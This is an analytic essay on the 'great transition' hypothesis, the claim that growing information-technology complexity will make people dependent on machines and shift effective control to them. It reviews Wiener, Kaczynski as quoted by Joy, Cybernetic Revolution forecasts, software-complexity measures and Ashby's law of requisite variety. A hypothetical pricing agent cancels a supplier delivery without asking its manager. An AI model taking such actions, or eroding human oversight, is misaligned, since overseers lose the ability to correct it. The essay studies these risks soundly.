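# Does growing information-technology complexity make people dependent on machine intelligence? The "great transition" hypothesis

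## What the hypothesis claims and where it comes from

The "great transition" is a hypothesized shift from an economy whose decisions are made by people to one whose decisions are made by machines. According to the hypothesis, information technology (computers, their programs and the networks between them) is becoming too complex and too fast for people to manage, and only machine intelligence can manage it. Machine intelligence here means software that chooses actions or makes judgements in cases its programmers did not spell out. People therefore hand over one decision after another, at first by choice and later because they cannot do without the machines, until machines run the whole economy.

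The great transition hypothesis is easy to confuse with two related debates. It concerns who makes decisions, which separates it from forecasts of mass unemployment. A firm could keep all its staff and still let software decide what they do. The hypothesis also differs from the literature on the "AI control problem", which deals mostly with machines far more capable than people. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concentrates on a superintelligence that improves itself and argues that nobody could fully control it. For the great transition, obedient software of modest ability would be enough if people could no longer do without it.

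### The five links

The argument has five links, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The complexity of information technology outgrows human capacity. Complexity means the number of parts in a system, and of the interactions between them, that someone must understand to predict or repair it. It would count against this link if engineers went on predicting and repairing ever larger systems as reliably as before, with only division of labour, careful design and conventional tools.
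2. Machine intelligence fills the gap. It would count against this link if simpler designs, more staff or programs with fixed rules did the job equally well, or if the machines brought in more faults than they removed.
3. Delegation becomes dependence. It would count against this link if organisations that had relied on a machine for years switched it off and carried on at a bearable cost.
4. Dependence shifts control. It would count against this link if people who could not do without a system still overruled it, changed its aims and got their way.
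5. The shift spreads to the whole economy. The end state is a machine-run economy, in which machines make most decisions on production, prices, investment and hiring without case-by-case human judgement. It would count against this link if such decisions stayed within a few fast, data-rich trades while people went on deciding everywhere else.

Counting parts is not enough to test the claim about complexity. A processor contains billions of transistors, but a programmer who uses it needs to know only what its instructions do. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, a paper on whether societies keep growing more complex once their growth slows, notes that components often contain the complexity. Total complexity can then rise for decades while the amount any one person must understand stays the same. The definition above therefore leaves out parts that nobody needs to understand.

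The hypothesis is less likely to be true than any one of its links. Suppose a reader gives each of the five links an 80 per cent chance, provided that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why strong evidence for one link adds little support for the conclusion. A machine-run economy could also arise because firms hand decisions to software to save money, even where their staff understand everything it does. The spread of automation alone is therefore not evidence that complexity is causing it.

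### An example: software that sets prices

An imaginary shop sells 20,000 products online. Its manager used to set prices in a weekly meeting by adding a fixed markup to each product's cost. A program that adds 30 per cent to every cost would be ordinary automation, because its programmer has specified what to do in each case. The shop instead buys a program that learns from past sales and competitors' prices and sets a new price for each product every hour. This program counts as machine intelligence because it can price a product that wasn't in the data it learned from.

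In the first year the shop only delegates, which means it hands a decision to a machine but keeps the practical ability to take it back. The old list is still in order, the staff know how to use it, and competitors change their prices slowly. If the program goes wrong on Monday, the staff can meet on Tuesday and fix the problem.

Five years later the pricing staff have left, the list is out of date and competitors change their prices every few minutes. The manager can still switch the program off, but the shop would lose too much money before she could train anyone to replace it. People are dependent on a machine in this sense when taking a decision back from it would do too much harm or take longer than they have. This can happen even if the program is the same as in the first year, because the shop and its market have changed.

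Throughout, the manager keeps formal control, the legal or organisational right to decide. She is still entitled to override any price. Effective control is more demanding, because it requires the knowledge, time and means to reject the machine's proposal and make a different decision hold. She lacks it if she cannot tell whether €14.90 for a lamp is a mistake, or if 20,000 new prices an hour leave her no time to check. One of the many definitions of control that Yampolskiy collected comes close to this. It describes the human ability "to retain or regain control" of a situation that involves an AI system, especially when people cannot understand or instruct the system in the usual way.

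Dependence and the loss of effective control often occur together, but either can occur alone, so a shift in control needs a separate argument. The shop may be unable to return to pricing by hand even though its manager can still freeze the price of baby milk whenever she likes. If she approves every proposal because she understands none of them, she has little effective control, even with the old list ready for use.

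Finally, suppose the manager tells the software to sell off the garden furniture by the end of August. The software checks rival offers, lowers prices, books advertisements and cancels the supplier's next delivery without asking her. It is now an AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. A clerk at the supplier may still need two days to confirm the cancellation. The clerk is then the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step, which limits the speed of the whole process however fast the agent works.

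### The name

It is not known who first called this idea the "great transition". The Russian AI specialist Sergey Shumsky is a possible source, but there is no good reason to credit him with the hypothesis. According to the publisher's summary of his *Vospitanie mashin* (Educating Machines), which came out as an audiobook in 2021, machine intelligence marks the start of a transition to a new digital economy, with the risk that individuals and humanity as a whole lose control over their own destiny. The summary contains neither the name nor the argument from complexity. Shumsky also proposes a science of machine education that would give artificial minds human-like social instincts and values, which addresses a different worry, about the goals machines would have.

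In sustainability research, "Great Transition" has an older and better-known meaning that is almost unrelated to this hypothesis. Paul Raskin and colleagues used the phrase in 2002 for a hoped-for shift in world society towards solidarity, quality of life and living within ecological limits, which people would choose and steer.

### Earlier statements of the argument

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made part of the argument more than sixty years ago. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In December 1959 he lectured on automation at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal *Science* published an adapted text the following May. In that text, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the reassuring assumption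 that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore step in at any time. He traced the opposite fear, that machines would take control of mankind, back to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler.

Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But because a machine works faster than a person, they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when criticism is useless. Similarly, a driver may see a wall and still hit it before the car stops. To prevent a disaster, human understanding would have to keep pace with the machine's performance. Otherwise, Wiener wrote, people may act too slowly to keep "effective control".

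Wiener's evidence came from board games. Programs of the time learned checkers from the record of earlier games by changing the weight they gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of training and play, they could beat the people who had programmed them, although they remained clumsy in the endgame. Wiener concluded that their makers no longer had completely effective control of them. He added that this way of programming leaves the designer and operator without a real understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its result. The example supports his point about understanding but not a claim about dependence, since anyone could switch off a checkers program without consequence.

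Wiener compared the loss of control to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles are sound but send no signals about their position, so he cannot stand up. The owner of a fast machine may likewise be able to stop it but lack the information to know when. In his business example, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt over unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example is a weak illustration of speed, because six months is ample time to notice unsold stock and a monthly stock report would have saved the firm. It better illustrates that effective control requires timely information.

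Wiener also illustrated the gap between formal and effective control with the example of a clever Greek slave owned by a less intelligent Roman. He thought the slave must often have controlled his master's actions. He still expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of judgement for a long time, though that level would keep rising.

A passage in the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and terrorist whom the press called the Unabomber, makes the argument from complexity instead of speed. His bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The passage became famous because Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*. Joy had found it in a preprint of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, where Kaczynski's name appears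 only on the next page. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

Kaczynski began by assuming that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. Either the machines then make all their own decisions, or people keep control over them. In the first case, he expected people to drift into dependence on the machines rather than surrender power voluntarily or lose it in a machine revolt. As problems grew more complex and machines more intelligent, people would let machines make more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running might become too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines would then be in effective control, and people could not turn them off because doing so "would amount to suicide".

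Kaczynski's argument is close to the great transition hypothesis, but the motive for delegating is different. His people start to delegate while they can still decide for themselves, because machines get better results. Society later becomes too complex for them to take the decisions back. In the great transition hypothesis, complexity makes people start delegating. A bank that lets software approve loans because the software makes fewer errors therefore fits Kaczynski's account well, but it is no evidence that loans have become too complex for bankers. He was also writing about the complexity of society in general, with no special role for computers. He starts by assuming that machines do everything better than people, and since such machines can fill any gap, this assumption guarantees the second link.

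Kaczynski predicted that if people kept control, a tiny elite would run the large systems and everyone else would live at its mercy, because nobody would need their work. Most people could therefore lose control of the systems they depend on without any machine gaining it, a possibility that is easy to miss when the question is framed only as people versus machines.

According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), sensationalists had pounced on the Kaczynski quotation, but Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication. He feared that small groups could use knowledge alone to build engineered organisms, robots and nanoscale machines that copy themselves. He also made a general point about complexity, that changes to a system with many interacting parts cascade in ways that are hard to predict, as when the overuse of antibiotics led to resistant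 bacteria. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected competition, rather than complexity, to lead to an economy of machines. Moravec thought that robotic industries in a completely free market would drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond human reach, although governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output.

The broadest forecast of machine decision-making comes from a theory of world history that the Russian scholars Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Andrey Korotayev set out in *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging* (2024). They rank a Cybernetic Revolution with the agrarian and industrial revolutions and date it from around 1950 to the 2090s or soon after. It centres on two kinds of technical system. A self-regulating system controls a complex process with one particular function, and car navigation is an early form. A self-managing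 system also manages itself and can reconfigure its functions when conditions change. They predict that such systems will make decisions with less and less human intervention, and eventually with none. They expect these systems to rise after the mid-2030s, when human administration starts to lose importance, and to dominate in the 2070s and 2080s. In his review, *The Cybernetic Revolution*, Harper (2026) infers that the resulting hierarchy of systems will be beyond human control, a prospect he finds both intriguing and frightening.

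The three scholars expect this revolution's breakthrough to come in medicine, because ageing populations want longer and healthier lives. They compare medicine's role to that of cotton, where the Industrial Revolution began. Information technology does not drive the revolution but is one of seven fields on their list, alongside medical, additive, nano-, bio-, robotic and cognitive technologies. They support the forecast with patent counts. Patents in the seven fields have kept rising since 1985, while those in formerly leading technologies fell until 2005, recovered for about a decade and then fell again. But patent counts measure invention, and the theory's central forecast is about whether people or machines will make the decisions in the firms that use the inventions.

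*The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (Grinin, Grinin and Grinin, 2024), which the two Grinins wrote with Igor Grinin, addresses AI directly. They observe that AI has begun to enter supervisory and even administrative relations, a trend they connect in part with the Covid-19 lockdowns. They stress the danger of monopoly by states, intelligence services and large corporations. Complexity contributes to this danger because the cost of a chip factory rises exponentially as chips become more complex, which leaves production in very few hands. In this account, complexity shifts control from many people to a few, not to machines. They also describe an accelerating AI race, which is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that technological progress slows until the mid-2030s, unless AI is an exception to that slowdown.

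Related ideas appear under other names elsewhere in the study of world systems. *General Complexity Evolution* (2023) warns of "technological dependence of interconnected brittle systems", which it attributes to society's slowness in recognising and curbing the harms of technology. This is close to the hypothesis's link between delegation and dependence.

The three main precursors cover different parts of the chain:

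| Statement | Complexity outgrows people | Machines fill the gap | Delegation becomes dependence | Control shifts | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | In part: understanding comes too late | In part: machines excel at some tasks, the brain at higher levels | Not asserted | Yes, through speed | Not asserted |
| Kaczynski, as quoted by Joy | Yes, for society in general | Assumed from the start | Yes | Yes, to machines or to an elite | Assumed: machines do all the work |
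| Cybernetic Revolution, as summarised by Harper | Not asserted | Yes, but not because of complexity | Not asserted | Yes, as human intervention fades | Yes, by the 2070s and 2080s |

None of the three makes the claim that distinguishes the great transition hypothesis, that the complexity of information technology itself forces people to hand decisions over to machines. Later work has mostly developed the last steps of the argument, as in the economist W. Brian Arthur's idea of an autonomous economy and the thesis of gradual disempowerment, according to which people lose influence step by step as machines replace them. The claim about complexity has no comparable body of work behind it, so the evidence for it has to come from the history of information technology.

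## How the complexity of information technology grows and how it is measured

The complexity that matters for the great transition hypothesis is what someone must understand about a system to do a given task. No instrument measures this, because it varies with the task, so researchers count things that are easier to see, such as lines of code, dependencies between software packages, calls between the services behind a website, and published security flaws.

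### Lines of code

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the best public records of its growth. Leemhuis reported in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that its source code passed 20 million lines in mid-2015 and 40 million just under ten years later. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) gives 39,819,522 lines for version 6.13, released in January 2025, and 40,063,856 for the first test release of version 6.14 soon afterwards. By mid-2026, the first test release of version 7.2 had about 43.2 million lines. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, sk checked this figure with four counting programs.

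This growth is steady. Leemhuis puts it at about 400,000 lines per version, and the eight steps from 6.14 to 7.2 added about 390,000 each. Because each version adds a similar number of lines to a larger total, the percentage growth rate falls. It averaged about 7 per cent a year between 2015 and 2025, when the total doubled, and is now between 5 and 6 per cent.

Even a simple line count depends on what is included. In *Lines by C vs Rust*, a February 2026 comment on the Linux news site LWN, tux3 (2026) gave a total of only 36.6 million lines for version 6.19 of the Linux kernel. That total covers three programming languages and omits the rest of the source tree.

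A line count also overstates what any one person must understand. More than half of the kernel consists of drivers, which let it operate particular kinds of hardware. Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* attributes nearly 6.4 million lines to the driver for AMD graphics chips alone. A computer without such a chip never runs those lines, and someone who repairs a network driver doesn't need to read them. But a line count can also understate difficulty, because ten lines that let two programs change the same data at the same time may be harder to understand than thousands of lines that do one thing after another.

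### Dependencies and calls

A software package depends on another if it needs that package in order to work. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) examined the networks of dependencies in public collections from which programmers download ready-made packages. It found that these networks kept growing, but found only partial support for the idea that they also became more complex. Its indicator of complexity was the average number of direct dependencies per package, which stays the same if the number of packages and the number of dependencies both double.

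That ratio leaves out indirect dependencies. If package A needs B and B needs C, a fault in C can break A, even though C is not on A's list. The ratio also gives the same weight to a package that formats dates and to one that the whole design depends on. A new dependency often saves effort, because a programmer who uses someone else's encryption package doesn't need to understand encryption in detail.

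Large websites consist of many separate programs, called services, that send each other requests. The online shop from the pricing example might have one service for search, another for stock and a third for payment. Its engineers can map which service calls which, but the map won't show how the services behave under strain. Suppose the payment service slows down and the checkout page resends every unanswered request three times. The payment service then receives four times its normal traffic when it is already struggling, but the map looks the same. Such a map also covers only one company at one moment, so it can't show how the complexity of information technology as a whole changes over time.

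### Published vulnerabilities

The catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) assigns an identifying number to each publicly reported security flaw. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from a research institute that follows trends in AI, gives monthly counts by date of publication. They add up to these annual totals:

| Year | Published CVE records |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 |
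| 2021 | 19,862 |
| 2022 | 24,647 |
| 2023 | 28,312 |
| 2024 | 39,718 |
| 2025 | 47,801 |
| 2026, to 21 November | 100,928 |

The monthly count rose from 4,235 in October 2025 to 17,004 in October 2026. Growing complexity cannot explain this, because the world's software did not become four times as complex in a year. A better explanation is that people began searching existing software with much stronger tools. Epoch AI notes that a large jump coincided with the announcement on 7 April 2026 of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, described as able to find vulnerabilities on its own. By 22 May, Anthropic claimed the model had helped identify more than ten thousand bugs of high or critical severity, not all of them public.

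In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a non-profit organisation, predicted a median of 59,427 new CVE records for 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The count passed that median in September.

Part of the earlier growth came from changes in reporting. The Linux project gained the right to assign its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and then gave them to thousands of bug fixes. jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) adds that nobody in the CVE system checks for duplicates, that some totals may include records the system later rejected, and that many entries describe crashes with no effect on security. The catalogue also omits flaws that nobody has found or reported.

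Many of the new reports are serious, however. Records of high or critical severity rose from 1,718 in October 2025 to 8,491 a year later, or from 41 to 50 per cent of the total. If better tools can find so many serious faults in software already in use, its makers didn't understand it well enough. But the figures don't show whether makers understood their software better in the past.

The volume of reports can also become a burden in itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to aim to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE record in its own database. NIST (2026) gave up that aim after submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. It now adds details only to records that meet certain criteria and treats the rest as lowest priority. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) uses a filter with a similar purpose,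 classing a flaw as "actionable" only if attackers are known to have exploited it or a scoring system rates the chance of exploitation above 10 per cent. So when a workload becomes too large, people can leave part of it undone instead of handing it to a machine, though how safe this is depends on how well they choose what to leave.

### Lehman's laws of software evolution

The best-known theory of why software becomes more complex is the set of laws of software evolution that the computer scientist Manny Lehman and his colleagues began to formulate in the 1970s. Lehman eventually had eight laws, and *Variability and Evolution in Systems of Systems* (2013) summarises those most relevant here. The law of continuing change holds that a system becomes less and less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it to its changing environment. Under the law of continuing growth, they must also keep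 adding functions to satisfy its users. The law of increasing complexity holds that these changes make a system more complex unless someone works to simplify it.

Tax software shows how complexity can grow. Each year parliament changes the rules, and a programmer with a deadline adds an exception to the existing code. The next programmer must check every new rule against all the old exceptions. A thorough rewrite would remove many of them, but it would take time and add nothing customers can see. Programmers call the postponed work technical debt.

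The word "unless" makes the law of increasing complexity hard to refute. A program that becomes more complex fits the law, and so does one that becomes simpler, because someone is assumed to have done the necessary work. Testing the law would require measuring that work separately. The law is more useful as a claim that keeping a changing system understandable takes continual effort. The great transition hypothesis needs the stronger claim that this effort eventually exceeds what people can supply.

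The original evidence for Lehman's eight laws was thin. *The Divine Software Engineering Comedy* (2025), a polemical essay, complains that he derived them all from a single system and that researchers have discovered no new ones since. Later studies mostly supported the laws, but *Opportunities and Challenges Applying Functional Data Analysis* points out that most of these studies covered commercial software with unpublished code, and often only one or a few systems. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, allow broader tests.

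These tests support continuing growth fairly well. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) found continuing growth in almost all the open-source projects it examined. But the growth was uneven, whereas Lehman had expected a statistically smooth pattern. The study tracked entropy, a measure of unpredictability in information theory. Entropy could stay almost level over 200 commits (recorded changes to the code), or double within 50 commits and then drop by 10 to 50 per cent. Lehman had allowed that the pattern might depend on how people developed software at the time, and he had mainly studied privately managed projects.

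The evidence for increasing complexity is weaker. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) measured the complexity of 108 relatively small open-source projects as the product of coupling and lack of cohesion. Coupling is the extent to which the parts of a program depend on one another, and lack of cohesion is the extent to which a single part mixes unrelated tasks. This measure rose in one group of 38 projects and fell in another group of 17. Eleven of those 17 projects grew in size, so a program can become better organised as it grows.

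*A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that researchers have treated the kernel as a prime example in favour of the laws, and that its developers continually reduce technical debt. Decades of growth have therefore not made the kernel unmanageable, but its developers have had to keep working on its structure. AI coding tools could add to this work by producing more tangled code, or reduce it by making code easier to tidy up.

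### Interactions and modules

A more general reason to expect complexity to exceed people's ability to manage it is that possible interactions grow faster than the number of parts. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the parts from 100 to 200 roughly quadruples the pairs, from 4,950 to 19,900. If any part might affect any other, an engineer may have to check all of these pairs. Groups of three or more parts would add further combinations. Whoever controls the system needs a suitable response to each disturbance that such interactions can cause, a principle that cyberneticians call requisite variety.

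The main objection is that engineers do not build systems in which everything can affect everything else. In 1962 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems are usually nearly decomposable. Their parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them, so one can study each group more or less by itself. Ten years later the software engineer David Parnas turned a similar idea into a design rule he called information hiding. Each module, or self-contained section of a program, should hide one design decision that is likely to change. Other modules use that module only through a fixed interface, a short description of what it accepts and returns. A programmer can then change how a module stores customer addresses without changing any other module.

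Suppose the 100 parts are divided into ten modules of ten, and each module connects to the others only as a unit. Each module has 45 internal pairs, for a total of 450, and the modules form another 45 pairs among themselves. That makes 495 pairs, compared with 4,950 without modules. Doubling the system to 200 parts in 20 modules roughly doubles the number of pairs, to 900 + 190 = 1,090, compared with 19,900 without modules.

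A single layer of modules only postpones the problem, because the number of modules also grows. With 1,000 parts in modules of ten, the 100 modules form 4,950 pairs, more than the 4,500 pairs of parts inside them. Grouping the modules in tens, then grouping those groups in tens, and so on, solves this. For n parts, where n is a power of ten, the total is 5(n − 1) pairs, or just under five per part however large the system becomes.

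The usual reply is that real modules leak, meaning they affect one another in ways their interfaces do not describe. The shop's search and payment services may have a clean interface and still share a database, so that a badly written search holds up every payment. Even the processor, whose inner workings programmers can normally ignore, can leak. Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws that researchers published in January 2018, let a program infer data it had no right to read, partly from tiny differences in how long the processor took to fetch information.

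The importance of leaks depends on how their number grows. The table below assumes, purely for illustration, that one in every hundred possible pairs of parts in different modules interacts when it shouldn't.

| Parts | Pairs without modules | One layer of modules | Modules grouped at every level | Pairs that leak at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 | 495 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 9,450 | 4,995 | 4,950 |
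| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 544,500 | 49,995 | 499,500 |

At 100 parts, the leaks add 9 per cent to the number of planned interactions. At 1,000 parts there are almost as many leaks as planned interactions, and at 10,000 there are about ten times as many. But if each part leaks to the same small number of others however large the system is, the number of leaks grows only in proportion to the number of parts, and Simon's and Parnas's answer still works.

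The first link of the hypothesis therefore depends on whether unplanned interactions per part increase as systems grow. None of the usual counts measures this. The data on the 108 open-source projects come closest, because coupling measures how much modules depend on one another, and they give some support to Simon and Parnas. But the projects were small, and unplanned interactions that grow with the number of possible pairs of parts would cause the most harm in large systems. They would also be hardest to control where many firms connect their software, since no single designer can reorganise the whole system.

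### Curves over cosmic history

A separate literature treats complexity as growing along a single curve, from the early universe to the computer. Its most influential figure is Ray Kurzweil, the inventor in whose book Joy found the Kaczynski passage. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" as the claim that technology as a whole grows exponentially. In this account, every individual technology eventually levels off, but new technologies build on the old ones and each rises more steeply than the last. Kurzweil traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a "singularity" in the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge.

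Andrey Korotayev, one of the scholars behind the theory of the Cybernetic Revolution, thinks that Kurzweil misread his own data. The data are a list of milestones such as the origin of life and the Industrial Revolution, which the forecaster Theodore Modis compiled. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided one by the number of years between each milestone and the next to obtain a rate of change, y. For year t, his best fit was

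y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This curve is a hyperbola, so unlike an exponential curve, it becomes infinite at a particular date, here 2029. The formula gives about one milestone per century for 1829 and about one per millennium for the year 29. After each milestone, the next one comes when a little less than half of the time left until 2029 has passed.

The fit is extremely close, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect, but such a fit is easy to get. Suppose a list has one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. Each gap is nine tenths of the time between the earlier event and today, so the rates lie exactly on a hyperbola, whatever the events were. A historian who remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones will produce roughly this kind of list. Korotayev had many complaints about the choice and dating of the milestones. He began to take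 the milestones seriously when a list by the physicist Alexander Panov, drawn from other sources, gave almost the same curve, with a singularity in 2027. But compilers who use different sources can still have the same bias towards recent events.

Korotayev does not expect infinitely fast progress either. His curve has the same form as one that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to fall below that curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev therefore reads the singularity as a sign that acceleration is ending, and he believes the slowdown in technology has already begun.

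Modis also expects a slowdown, but for a different reason. He assumes that all the milestones on his list are equally important and defines importance as added complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone, so the sooner the next milestone comes, the more complexity the previous one added. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, to the accumulated complexity. Both matched the past about equally well, except that the exponential curve overshot the latest point. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone for about 2033, while the exponential curve predicted five between 2009 and 2021. Modis saw none in that period and concluded that complexity was at its peak.

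He later counted the arrival of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years ahead of his forecast. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) analyzes 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. Modis again placed the peak around the present and expected the next milestone in about 2050. ChatGPT supplied 25 of the 128 events behind the list, although he checked and edited them. He admits that recent milestones may seem closer together because people remember recent events better, but he thinks the greatest ones would be remembered anyway. The objection still applies to the latest entries, because adding the smartphone to the list would shorten the gaps and change the curve.

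We can learn little about software from these curves. Only three of Modis's 14 milestones fall in the computer age, and two of those combine computing with other advances. One groups the transistor with nuclear energy and DNA, and the other groups the internet with the sequencing of the human genome. Three points are too few to establish a trend in information technology. More importantly, the time between great inventions doesn't indicate how much an engineer must understand to repair a payment system. The Linux kernel could still gain 400,000 lines with every version even if milestones became rarer, and better modules could still make programs easier to understand even if milestones came faster.

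Fisher and Severini object to both camps on historical grounds. They argue that Modis, by calling S-curves natural, assumes the pattern that needs explaining. Modis once predicted that internet use would level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it is now around 92 per cent. Fisher and Severini worry more about curves that make an outcome look inevitable, because companies and governments that believe in it will race to get there first and may bring it about. The same could happen with the great transition. A bank that expects machines to run its business sooner or later may connect its systems more tightly and stop training staff to work without them. The resulting complexity would be partly the bank's own choice, even if it followed a predicted curve.

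## Why human capacity may become the limit, and whether machines can replace it

People may be able to cope with unplanned interactions even if these multiply as systems grow, so the great transition hypothesis also requires that human capacity has a limit and that information technology will exceed it. The most precise argument for such a limit is a theorem by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cybernetician.

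### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's theorem is about regulators, meaning anything that acts to keep outcomes steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or a data-centre engineer. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (Ashby, 1991), a reprint of a 1958 paper, applied the theorem to the control of complex systems. Variety is the number of different states something can take.

Ashby pictured regulation as a game with a table of outcomes, in which each row is a disturbance and each column is a response. A row comes up at random, the regulator sees it and picks a column, and the cell where they cross gives the outcome. In the simplest version, no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always responds the same way gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

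Suppose there are 1,000 disturbances and 50 responses. Any particular outcome appears at most once in each of the 50 columns, so the regulator can bring it about for at most 50 of the disturbances. To cover all 1,000 disturbances, there must be at least 1,000 / 50 = 20 different outcomes. In general:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Ashby usually took logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction: V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses). With logarithms to base 2, the example becomes 9.966 − 5.644 = 4.322, which is the logarithm of 20. For a given set of disturbances, only more responses can lower the minimum number of outcomes. To produce the same outcome every time in this example, the regulator needs at least 1,000 responses.

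The result is a minimum, so having enough responses doesn't guarantee success. An engineer with 1,000 procedures will still fail if none fixes today's fault, or if she misreads the fault and picks the wrong procedure. The count also doesn't reflect how much the outcomes matter, and if the 20 outcomes are slightly different page-loading times, the differences may be unimportant.

The assumption that no outcome repeats within a column is often too pessimistic. If a battery can run a data centre for an hour, power cuts of one minute and 50 minutes are equally harmless, and the engineer need not respond to either. *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, K, to account for such passive buffering. If the same response gives the same outcome for up to 20 different disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes in the example falls from 20 to one.

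Ashby also cautioned that large systems are hard to regulate mainly because more parts usually bring more kinds of disturbance, not because of size itself. If the disturbances follow a pattern, their true variety may be much smaller than it looks. He thought that finding such a pattern was often the only hope for a regulator that could not increase its capacity.

The number of responses someone can make can also be much larger than the number of things she has to learn. Suppose ten computers can each be working or broken, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. An engineer who knows one repair for each computer can combine her ten repairs in 1,024 ways, which is enough variety to handle every state. But if the right repair for one computer depends on the state of the other nine, she may need to learn a separate procedure for every state. Human capacity therefore runs out much sooner in systems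 whose parts interact in unplanned ways, which is why modularity matters.

The law is a theorem about tables, so no invention can overturn it, and a machine with too few responses will fail just as a person would. The law supports the great transition hypothesis only if people can't expand their own range of responses fast enough by hiring, training or writing better procedures.

### Bounded rationality and the crisis of control

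Herbert Simon, whom *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists among the people Ashby influenced, gave a reason to think human capacity may become the limit. From the 1940s he argued that people have too little knowledge, attention and computing power to compare all their options, a condition he called bounded rationality. Instead, they search until they find an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing.

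Machines have bounded rationality too. A database with 200 on/off settings has 2²⁰⁰ possible configurations, or about 10⁶⁰. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered only a tiny fraction, so it has to use shortcuts, as a human administrator does. The computer may do better by trying more configurations or using better shortcuts, but whether it does has to be tested for each task.

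Simon also thought that organisations exist partly to overcome the limits of individuals. They divide a problem among specialists and turn frequent decisions into routines. The sociologist James Beniger gave a similar account of the history of information technology in *The Control Revolution* (1986). Before steam power, goods travelled no faster than wind, water or animals could carry them, and merchants could keep track of their business by letter and in person. Steam engines then sped up factories and transport so much that firms lost track of what they were making and moving, which Beniger called a crisis of control.

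Railways faced this problem early. In October 1841, two passenger trains of the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on, killing two people. The company responded by defining who was responsible for each stretch of line and who reported to whom. Over the following decades, firms and governments added timetables, telegraphs, standard forms, punched-card machines and computers. Beniger stressed that many of these innovations worked by discarding information. A clerk using a standard form ignores almost everything about a customer, and so can handle thousands of different people in a few ways. In Ashby's terms, the form reduces the variety of the disturbances.

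Beniger's history supports the idea that technology can become too fast for existing methods of control. But it is evidence against the next step of the hypothesis, because people got through more than a century of this crisis with rules, offices and machines that did only what their designers had specified. A defender of the hypothesis has to explain why the same remedies won't work again.

### IBM's autonomic computing

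In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, told an audience at Harvard that the remedies were running out. He proposed "autonomic computing", computer systems that manage themselves according to goals people set. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious thought. Horn set out the case that October in IBM's manifesto *Autonomic Computing*, calling complexity the industry's most important challenge.

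Horn's first argument was about a shortage of IT workers. Some software already had more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers, and hundreds of thousands of IT jobs in the United States were unfilled. Horn cited unnamed estimates that the world would need more than 200 million IT workers to support a billion people and millions of businesses online, which he thought could happen within a decade. He added that having enough skilled people would still not solve the problem, because interconnected systems would need decisions faster than any person could make them, and improving their efficiency would involve more variables than any person could handle.

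IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess developed the idea into a design. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), they predicted that systems would soon be too large and complex for even the most skilled specialists to install, tune and maintain, and called autonomic computing "the only option remaining".

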